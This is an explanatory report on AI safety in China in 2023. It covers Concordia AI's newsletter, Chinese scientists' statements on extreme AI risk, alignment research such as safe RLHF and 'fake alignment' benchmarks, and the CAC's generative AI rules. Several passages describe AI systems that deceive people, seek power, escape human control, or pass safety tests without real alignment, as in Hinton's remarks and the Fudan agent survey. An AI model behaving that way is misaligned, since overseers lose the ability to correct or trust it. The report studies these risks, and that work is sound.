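# AI safety in China in 2023 and the launch of Concordia AI's newsletter

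## Concordia AI and the newsletter it started in 2023

*AI Safety in China* is an English-language newsletter about Chinese policy and research on AI risks. Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing, started it in late summer 2023. That year, China issued its first binding rules on generative AI, some of its best-known scientists warned publicly that advanced AI could escape human control, and its government set out a position on how countries should govern AI together.

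On the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that China was "more invested in AI safety and risk mitigation than many may realize." Ng recalled that after the release of ChatGPT, some influential people had framed AI as a zero-sum contest between China and Western countries, and had argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. Concordia AI therefore has a position to defend when it writes about China's record.

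### The organisation

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. According to *Brian Tse* (2023), a short biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), he had been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and by 2023 was also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. The organisation was previously called Concordia Consulting, and *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, an October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still used that name.

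*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) lists three lines of work for Concordia AI: advising on AI safety and governance in China, building up technical safety research there, and promoting international cooperation. Concordia AI has run a fellowship for young researchers in the field, which it calls China's first, and it hosts forums where Chinese and foreign laboratories meet.

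There is little public information about who funds Concordia AI. *AI Safety in China #1* opens with a statement that no government or political group funds the organisation or is affiliated with it, but the statement doesn't name any funders. Zhou, Ng and Tse added in May 2024 that Concordia AI had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but they didn't name the companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety groups, lists no grant to an organisation called Concordia AI in its rounds from late 2023 to 2026, which makes it less likely that the fund supported the organisation in those years.

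An organisation can also take no state money and still work close to the state. By the spring of 2024 Concordia AI held the post of deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. GovAI's *Brian Tse* now lists two further roles for Tse, as an adviser to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and as an expert for a think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Positions like these give the holder early knowledge of what officials are planning, and a reason to avoid harsh criticism.

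### Terms and agencies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Zhou, Ng and Tse give GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples, and also include narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering. Extreme risk is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, including mass casualties from misuse, loss of control and human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals and values that people intend.

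The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) is hard to translate because it covers both "safety" and "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse use "AI safety" for protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accidents or misuse, and "AI security" for protection of the systems themselves against attack. Some subjects belong to both, such as the use of a model to mount cyberattacks. A Chinese committee on AI 安全 may therefore be working on runaway models, stolen data or forbidden political content, and readers cannot tell which from its name. Several industry associations set up 安全 projects in 2023 and 2024, and Zhou, Ng and Tse found that most of that work was about content and data. They write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

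Three public bodies come up often. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data, and led work on the rules for generative AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led work on the rules for research ethics review and represented China at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. TC260, a national standards committee, writes the technical requirements that support the CAC's rules. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) arranged the country's AI policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary measures.

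### The first issue

Issue 1 came out no earlier than 15 August 2023, the date of its latest item. In it, Concordia AI promised an issue about every two weeks on China's role in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models." It planned to cover China's international positions, domestic governance, and technical research on safety and alignment. To give new readers context, the first issue covered the previous three months. It discussed two speeches at the United Nations Security Council, a draft AI law by legal scholars, the CAC's new rules for generative AI, a test of how well Chinese models reflect human values, and work at Peking University on safer training methods.

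Most items follow a fixed layout. A "Background" paragraph explains who acted and what standing they have. The content comes next, usually with links to the Chinese text and an English version. Concordia AI then gives its own interpretation under "Implications". Footnotes explain the ministries and political slogans.

For example, one short item covers a speech that Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, gave at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 26 May 2023. "Large Models are Changing the World" dealt mostly with the benefits of such models, but Li also mentioned developments that could harm humanity and called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Li said countries with advanced AI should cooperate on rules in the spirit of the "community of common destiny for humankind", a foreign policy slogan of President Xi Jinping. Li's second reason for joining in the rule-making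 was that only those who take part get a say and a place in the global competition.

Concordia AI wrote that, to its knowledge, no head of a major Chinese technology company had previously spoken in public about loss of control over AI. It considered Baidu a trend-setter because the company had one of the best Chinese language models at the time, and it thought the remarks could signal that Baidu was open to discussing safety with foreign developers.

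The claim that Li was first is about the public record and is rightly hedged. The idea about foreign developers is a guess. Li spoke of cooperation between countries, and the card-table line sounds at least as much like a bid for influence as a worry about safety. The key takeaways at the top of the issue include only the speech's warning about loss of control, although the speech was mainly about how useful large models are.

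### The rest of 2023

Concordia AI seems to have kept to its two-week plan for about a month. *AI Safety in China #4* covers developments from 20 September onward, so issues 2 and 3 presumably covered events up to that date. Issue 4 came out late, after the Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November. It covers the summit, a new dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, the final rules on ethics review, a draft TC260 standard for generative AI and several surveys of alignment research.

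Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* followed in late November or soon after. It leads with the agreement between Xi and US President Joe Biden to open government talks on AI, then covers policies from Shanghai and Guangdong, papers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and an article on AI risk by the computer scientist Gao Wen in the Central Party School's newspaper. In December, Concordia AI posted a long account of a governance forum in Hong Kong.

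Issue 4 was late because Concordia AI had been busy with *State of AI Safety in China*, a study of about 160 pages that it released on 23 October 2023. Concordia AI believed the study was the first attempt to map the whole field. Its six parts cover domestic governance, international governance, technical safety research, expert views, how AI laboratories govern themselves, and public opinion.

The report's main finding is that China had built powerful tools for domestic regulation, which it had not used against frontier risks but could later. These included a registry of algorithms, safety and security reviews for certain AI functions, and an ethics review system that was still being built. According to the executive summary, which *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduces, Chinese laboratories had taken a largely passive approach to frontier risks, and the safety tests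 they published dealt mostly with truthfulness and toxic content. Concordia AI counted at least thirteen notable laboratories with recent safety research, but found that the evaluations Chinese researchers had built did not focus on dangerous capabilities.

The count of thirteen groups depended on the criteria used. For the 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse required each group to have a senior researcher with at least three papers on frontier safety in about a year. Five of the thirteen dropped out, two others were merged into one entry, and four new groups were added, leaving eleven. Zhou, Ng and Tse still saw growing interest overall, and their count of papers supports this. It averaged nearly fifteen a month over the latest six months, up from six a month over the previous seven.

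Concordia AI found little evidence on public opinion and said so. The existing surveys were old, had few participants and often asked vague questions. They weakly suggested that Chinese people expected more good than harm from AI. One survey suggested that both the public and AI scholars thought artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) posed an existential risk but still wanted it developed, perhaps because they thought the risk was controllable. The next edition could add only one poll, which The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, ran in March 2024. It found that 63% of respondents agreed that continued development might lead to loss of control, but more than two-thirds of them were under 35, and the poll did not define "loss of control". This evidence is too weak to support confident claims about what the Chinese public thought of extreme AI risk in 2023.

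The study reached its intended readers. Tse shared it with other participants at Bletchley, and Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. The newsletter had just over 700 subscribers by May 2024, a small readership that included governments, AI laboratories, think tanks and the press. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, argued, much as Ng had, that outsiders understood Chinese views on AI safety poorly because they believed the country had no interest in the subject.

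### The newsletter as a source

The newsletter is a good source for dates, names and the content of documents, because readers can follow its links and check. The "Background" paragraphs are also useful, since a professor who warns about AI may also sit on a MOST advisory committee, which affects how much weight to give the warning. Concordia AI also prints news that goes against its own case. *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of advanced AI, but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

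Concordia AI often took part in the events and research its newsletter covered. It co-hosted the June 2023 forum on AI safety that closes issue 1, and Tse attended the Bletchley summit that opens issue 4. Tse and two colleagues also helped write the alignment survey that heads issue 4's technical section. At the Hong Kong forum in December, Concordia AI chaired the session on frontier AI and released a draft report, then described the forum to its subscribers as arguably China's most significant AI conference on governance. It was open about its role each time. Still, when one small organisation convenes a discussion and then reports it as a sign of growing interest, a reader abroad may count the same interest twice.

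What the newsletter leaves out is a bigger problem than Concordia AI's involvement. In the item on the scholars' draft law, for example, Concordia AI notes that the draft is mostly about promoting innovation, but spends nearly all of its analysis on the provisions that bear on frontier risk. That focus is right for a newsletter about extreme risk, but twenty items chosen this way will make extreme risk look like a leading concern of Chinese policy, whether or not it was one.

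The "Implications" paragraphs lean in the same direction, mostly through the word "could". Concordia AI wrote that the CAC's registry and reviews could help manage extreme risks in future, and that TC260's test criteria could later apply to frontier models if policymakers wanted that. In the next issue, it suggested that a testing centre planned in Shanghai could lead to a national institution. Each statement is fair on its own, but they all describe what the state was able to do and reveal very little about what it meant to do. Concordia AI usually acknowledges this in the newsletter, but a hurried reader will miss it.

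Concordia AI also argues the case openly elsewhere. In a Time opinion piece, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse attacked the idea that Chinese indifference to AI safety excuses an American race. Catherine Thorbecke gave a rather different picture in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, published in The Straits Times on 15 September 2026. She wrote that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, and that it dismissed the latest American alarm about rogue systems as fearmongering. Five days earlier, the newsletter had led with China's AI regulator flagging loss of control and biological risks. Both accounts can be true, and it would be hard to judge the balance from only one of them.

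Concordia AI has responded to some of these concerns. In a statement on conflicts of interest, Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that the organisation's work inside China puts it in a unique position to understand the field, that they believe their findings are objective, and that no paying client was involved in the report. This addresses the concern about money, as far as a statement can, but not the concern about selection. The better defence on selection is that the newsletter's first issue announced its focus in its second paragraph.

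### The newsletter since 2023

The newsletter never returned to its two-week schedule for long. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered three months at once because staff had been taking part in the AI summit in France and in other research, and Concordia AI promised monthly issues from then on. Issue 31 appeared on 29 October 2026, by which time a two-week schedule kept since August 2023 would have produced more than eighty issues. The pace has picked up lately, with four numbered issues between 10 September and 29 October 2026. The newsletter now has named authors, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, and separate sections for analysis and for safety evaluations.

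Concordia AI now publishes more than the newsletter's numbered issues. Its *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024, covers five of the six areas in the October 2023 study, omitting public opinion. Full editions of the study followed in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks. *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast with Tse, lists the framework beside a technical report that evaluates more than twenty models.

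Since then Concordia AI has begun measuring the risks itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models independently of their developers, and a second version launched in Shanghai in July 2026. The platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a Concordia AI delegation went to San Francisco in October 2026 to brief OpenAI staff.

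## Chinese scientists and companies on extreme AI risk, March to December 2023

Two open letters from American non-profit groups gave Chinese scientists an early chance in 2023 to take a public position on extreme AI risk. The first, dated 22 March, was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products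 already on the market.

### Who signed, and who objected

Two of the Chinese signatories, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun, were prominent figures. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and advises MOST on AI governance, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Huang ran the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three leading researchers, traces Huang's interest in the subject to 2015, when he wrote, mostly hopefully, about a machine "superbrain".

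Other signatories expressed quite different worries in interviews for the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University feared that AI would outgrow people within a couple of years. Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology wanted large companies to coordinate their work, mentioned job losses, and did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, talked about asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while the university worked out its rules. The fact that a Chinese expert signed this letter is therefore only weak evidence that they were concerned about human extinction.

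The best-known Chinese critic of the call for a pause was Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360. Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry*, reported that Zhou considered not developing the technology the biggest security risk, because it would raise productivity and make countries more competitive. Zhou thought Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 and that it was too early for them to worry. But according to Jiang, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause*, he also predicted that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would become conscious and might even evolve into a new species, and admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems.

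For the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), Zeng Yi and colleagues surveyed 566 people across China through an anonymous online questionnaire. About 27% supported the proposed pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect. Supporters cited opaque models, loss of control and threats to human existence. Some sceptics thought the benefits outweighed the harm, while others thought that nobody would really stop or that large models were overrated.

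Respondents agreed far more on regulation. About 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, including 83% of those who opposed the pause and 81% of those who worked on large models.

The sample was not representative, since 85% of respondents had already used products built on large models. The results are also hard to compare with American polling. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* cites a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 51% of US adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The American respondents were told that technology leaders had signed the letter, which may have raised support, and three in ten Chinese respondents chose the answer that a pause would not work. The real gap between the two countries was probably smaller than the gap between the poll results.

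The second letter, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May, four days after Baidu's Robin Li had spoken about loss of control. In it, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories at the release. The three from China were Zeng Yi; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had become a dean at Tsinghua University; and Zhan Xianyuan, also of Tsinghua. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of the three was then the head of a Chinese AI company.

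The statement committed its signatories to nothing, so it was easier to sign than the call for a pause, but it was much more explicit about extinction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, argues that the presence of senior Chinese figures on this statement and at the Bletchley summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. The summit probably contributed more than the three signatures, since the government itself took part.

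### The Beijing forum and the Shanghai conference

BAAI held its annual conference in Beijing on 9 and 10 June, less than two weeks after the extinction statement. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* describes a particular focus on AI risks and ethics, and lists Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister at MOST, among the opening speakers. A forum on AI safety and alignment took up the whole of the second day, with Concordia AI as moderator and one of the hosts. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, the University of California, Berkeley, Tsinghua and Peking University gave talks.

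Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened the forum by video. He told the audience that China had some of the world's best AI talent and that aligning advanced systems would take the best minds from everywhere (Zheng, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*). According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he wanted countries to agree on international norms through an inclusive process and to build trust through safety measures that others could verify. He also wanted researchers to share more of their technical safety work. He saw promise in scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, highlighted Altman's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog.

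Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, then held a dialogue. Russell compared AI with aircraft engineering, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Engineers can explain how an aircraft's shape and engines keep it in the air, but nobody can yet relate a large language model's internal workings to its behavior. Russell worried most that technology companies were competing without restraint and had said they would not stop. He said people could lose control of their future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans.

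Yao was at least as worried about the people behind AI as about AI itself. Yao said a program's owners might want it to change how people behave and hide that intention in complex code. People therefore had to settle their own conflicts, in Yao's view, before deciding how to control AI. Yao called for a consensus on governance before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI) or an arms race began.

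Huang Tiejun argued that people would find it hard to control something more intelligent than themselves, and that researchers knew too little about building safe AI to end the discussion. The previous day, he had presented WuDao 3.0, a family of open-source models that included language models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. The pause letter applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so WuDao 3.0 did not conflict with it. Still, the conference fairly reflected BAAI's priorities. Its new testing platform, FlagEval, had more than 84,000 questions, and its three main dimensions were accuracy, efficiency and robustness, with danger not among them.

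Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had just left Google, gave the closing speech. He now expected superintelligence sooner than before, and feared above all that such systems would become very good at deceiving people. A system that can deceive people can get them to act for it, so keeping it away from physical controls would not be enough. Hinton saw one small advantage for humans. Because people build these systems, the systems may lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave to primates. But he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

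Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a sceptic of extreme AI risk, told the wider conference that existing systems lacked any grasp of the physical world and were nowhere near human intelligence. He expected future systems to stay controllable because their designers would set their goals.

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2023 seems to have added much less. Concordia AI's first issue covered that period and gave the Beijing forum its own section, but didn't mention the Shanghai conference. Its October study also named the BAAI conference, but not WAIC, as a place of in-depth discussion. Concordia AI co-hosted the Beijing forum, so it was not a neutral source. Stronger evidence is that its *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference describes that year's plenary session on AI safety as the first in WAIC's history, although Concordia AI had run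 a forum on frontier AI safety in Shanghai the year before (Concordia AI, 2024).

### Research on alignment

Chinese laboratories were also working on the faults of existing language models. In one of the more ambitious projects, the PAIR Lab at Peking University released Beaver, an open-source library for a method the lab named "safe RLHF".

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

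People want answers to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims sometimes conflict. If a user asks how to make a poison, a full recipe is more helpful than a refusal but also more dangerous. An annotator who must choose the "better" answer has to decide which aim matters more, and another annotator may decide differently, so the reward model learns a mixture of the two aims that nobody chose.

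In safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harm separately. Developers train a reward model R on the first set of judgments and a cost model C on the second, so that a more harmful answer has a higher cost. The language model has to earn as much reward as it can while its average cost stays within a limit:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over prompts and answers, and d is the limit. In training, developers combine the two scores as R − λC, where λ is the weight on harm. The weight rises while the average harm score is above the limit and falls while it is below, so developers do not have to guess the right trade-off in advance.

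The PAIR Lab trained its Beaver model from LLaMA, Meta's language model, and found that it beat Alpaca on measures of safety. Alpaca was an easy comparison because it was a simple research model with little safety training. In the first issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI said it was unclear how promising the method was. The method has weaknesses for extreme risks, because a limit on average harm can still allow a rare catastrophic answer, and the cost model can only learn about harms that human judges recognise.

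In July, researchers from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University released CValues, which they presented as the first test of values for Chinese-language models. Its two levels are safety, which is whether a model's answers contain harmful or risky content, and responsibility, which is whether they give positive guidance and show care for people. The team tested ChatGPT and nine Chinese models on safety, and ChatGPT came first. The only model they tested on responsibility, ChatPLUG-13B, did relatively well on environmental science and psychology, and worst on social science and law.

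The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University followed in November with FLAMES, a more rigorous test of the same question. It covered fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality, and its morality category included traditional Chinese virtues such as harmony, benevolence and courtesy. The researchers wrote detailed guidelines for human annotators and trained a separate model on the labelled answers to do the scoring. Anthropic's Claude scored highest of the 12 models tested, at only 63%. These scores are not a measure of catastrophic risk, since the test covers matters such as courtesy and data protection.

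A second November paper from the same two institutions cast doubt on safety tests in general. Its researchers noticed that models did much better on open-ended safety questions than on multiple-choice ones. A model might write an acceptable answer about fairness, for example, but fail to pick the acceptable answer from a list. Developers who use only one format can therefore easily overestimate how safe a model is. The researchers concluded that such models had memorised what safe answers look like without understanding why they are safe. They called this "fake alignment", a term that does not imply deliberate deception by the model. They built a test that covers the same issues in both formats and measures how consistent a model's answers are, and ran it on 14 models.

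According to Concordia AI, participants at the Hong Kong forum in December agreed that evaluations were important but limited. Zhou Bowen, who now heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, predicted there that aligning models would one day take more computing power than training them.

Chinese teams also worked on robustness, how well a model withstands deliberate attack, and found weaknesses in both Chinese and American models. Huawei and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried to get models to learn from their own mistakes by having them explain what was wrong with flawed answers. On one small model, this worked better than ordinary RLHF.

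Chinese researchers discussed extreme risk more openly in the surveys of the field they wrote that autumn. In September, a Fudan University team warned in a survey of AI agents that people might not be able to control the agents reliably, and that very capable ones could try to seize control of the world. Researchers at Tianjin University published two surveys, including one on evaluations that covered tests for power-seeking and self-awareness.

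The broadest paper was *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which a group of senior Chinese researchers and three Concordia AI staff released on 30 October. They divided the field into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment covers training a system to be aligned, including learning from feedback and keeping the system's behaviour stable in situations unlike its training data. Backward alignment covers checking afterwards that the system is aligned and governing how people use it. Under this scheme, safe RLHF belongs to forward alignment, while FLAMES and the work on fake alignment belong to backward alignment.

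Two weeks later, on 15 November, one of the survey's co-authors, Gao Wen, published an article in the *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and had briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018. In the article, Gao called for early steps to prevent loss of control, so that AI would not enslave and manipulate people. Concordia AI found the choice of readership especially interesting and thought Gao's remarks could influence policy. The article was mostly about development, however. Four of its six recommendations were about national strategy, the research system, talent and infrastructure. Of the other two, one was about law and ethics, including research to keep AI safe and controllable, and one was about international cooperation. Gao wrote again in December, for a newspaper under the Party's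 Publicity Department.

Chinese safety research has since focused more on extreme risks. By the spring of 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* listed work on chemical and biological misuse, on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and on power-seeking. Research on the inner workings of the largest models was still scarce.

The more recent assessment in Logogram rates the Shanghai AI Laboratory among China's most active safety groups and credits it with much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. It is more critical of SafeWork-R1, a model the laboratory presents as safe by design, because the model's training does not obviously differ from the usual methods. Despite Huang's warnings, BAAI has not become a major producer of safety research. Huang said in 2025 that the right response to danger was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear.

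### What companies did

Chinese companies did less about extreme risk in 2023 than Chinese scientists did. Leading American developers had promised to test their models with simulated attacks, pay outsiders who found flaws and watermark AI content. Some had also formed a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Concordia AI observed in issue 4 that Chinese companies preferred general statements on ethics and governance. Their published tests for toxic or untruthful content would not have shown whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

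The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed body in which Concordia AI later held a post, made the most promising attempt at joint action. On 8 October the alliance announced a project called "Deep Alignment" with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The alliance called aligning AI with human values "increasingly urgent" and planned to recruit partners, support tools for testing alignment and publish a practical guide for developers. Concordia AI hoped companies could use the alliance to agree on safety standards.

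By the spring of 2024, the alliance's new safety committee had published a benchmark that mostly covered content and data security. It also included two questions about AI "consciousness", which tested whether a model appealed for rights and whether it showed hostility to humanity. A model could pass both and still give competent help with a cyberattack.

Individual companies were also hard to assess from outside. In December 2023 a senior executive at Ant Group, the financial technology company, said nearly 20% of its technical staff working on large models worked on ethics, which outsiders could not check. Alibaba and Tencent published reports in December 2023 and January 2024 that discussed frontier risks at some length, and Tencent devoted a chapter to value alignment. There was less sign of this attention to safety in the models themselves. When DeepSeek described its V2 model in 2024,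 it named alignment with human values as its ultimate goal but reported no safety benchmark results.

Chinese companies have since made more specific promises but have been slow to keep them. Some signed the international safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and in 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Companies also signed commitments through CAICT, but DeepSeek did not join the second round in July 2025. Concordia AI later covered, in issue 24, a state-affiliated think tank's tests of coding models, which found that most of the models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

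External testing is now more regular. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the first batch of assessments for 2026, which Chinese companies can register for. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the Kimi models' cyberattack abilities.

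## China's rules for AI, from the April draft to December 2023

In 2023, Chinese companies tested their models mostly for toxic or untruthful answers, which were also the state's main concern. The CAC's first rules on algorithms covered what people could see online, and in 2023 the agency extended the same approach to chatbots.

### The algorithm registry and the deep synthesis rules

The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces them to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms chose what each user read. The Communist Party saw this as a threat to its control of the public agenda.

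These rules created the algorithm registry. Developers must register any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. They tell the CAC how they trained and deployed it and which datasets they used, and submit a security self-assessment. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the filing. Concordia AI's October 2023 report counted the registry among the powerful tools that China had not yet used against frontier risks.

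The deep synthesis rules took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover text, images, audio and video that algorithms generate or alter. Providers must label content that could mislead the public, register users under their real names and file their algorithms with the registry. The CAC had finished these rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They technically covered chatbots, but the CAC had written them with deepfakes in mind and soon decided it needed further rules.

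### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It published the final Interim Measures, dated 10 July, on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August. The table compares the Stanford DigiChina project's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the official Chinese text of the final measures, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

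| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for other development and use (Art. 2) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
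| Output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Response to banned content | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Users | Must give their real identity (Art. 9) | Must have a service agreement with the provider if they register (Art. 9) |
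| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and suspension (Art. 21) |
| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |

The change of scope matters most for extreme risk. A laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without falling under the Interim Measures, so long as it does not offer the model to the public in China. The final text also removed an ambiguity in the draft, whose Chinese wording can also be read as covering only those who develop or use AI to serve the public. The draft may therefore never have been as broad as DigiChina's English translation suggests.

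The CAC dropped the deadline for retraining but kept the requirement. Sun and Zeng wrote in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that providers now only had to stop, remove and report illegal content. But Article 14 also requires them to fix the problem through retraining or similar measures.

The political controls hardly changed. Providers still had to uphold "socialist core values" and prevent content that incited subversion or separatism. The CAC dropped a vague ban on anything that might disturb the economic or social order, but added one on content that harmed the country's image.

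Under Article 21 of the final Interim Measures, regulators first apply other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which allow fines well above the draft's maximum. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators use the Interim Measures' own penalties. These are a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem, then suspension if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Criminal liability also remains. A line-by-line comparison by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), confirms that the final version dropped the draft's own fine and the power to terminate a service. Sun and Zeng's summary, that the final version removed all references to fines and merely provided for suspension, can therefore mislead.

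Lawmakers have since added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, the first law listed in Article 21. A legal scholar quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) said the new provisions gave a firm legal basis for keeping AI trustworthy, reliable and controllable.

### Why the CAC softened the draft

There are three common explanations for the softer text: objections from experts and companies, a weak economy, and pressure from other ministries.

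The objections best explain particular clauses. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The final text adopted many of the experts' suggestions. The critics also had a strong technical case, because nobody could guarantee that all the data and output of a large language model were true. If the CAC had enforced that standard, it could hardly have approved any chatbot. The CAC approved the Interim Measures internally on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed, so it had probably begun to accept the criticism before then.

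The economy is a weaker explanation for the timing. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and American export controls that October had threatened China's supply of advanced chips. Both problems already existed when the CAC wrote its strict draft, so they help explain why officials would listen to companies, but not why the text changed between April and July.

The CAC issued the draft alone, while seven agencies issued the final version. Four agencies had already signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and three the rules on deep synthesis, so the number of agencies matters less than the presence of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. The NDRC signed for the first time and came second, and the order of signatures in China partly reflects bureaucratic influence. The final text also gained articles on promoting chips, computing power and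 shared training data, which are closer to the NDRC's work than to the CAC's. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, infers that the text was a compromise after intense negotiations within the government. This is plausible, but there is no public record of those negotiations.

Zhang goes further and argues that the Interim Measures offered the Chinese public little protection and mainly served as a signal to investors and officials that the state wanted AI to grow. She warns that this leniency could let regulation fall behind and lead to accidents or even disasters. Her argument is convincing on privacy and intellectual property, where the measures mostly repeat existing law, but less so on political content, where companies still needed the regulator's agreement before launching a chatbot.

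### The first approvals

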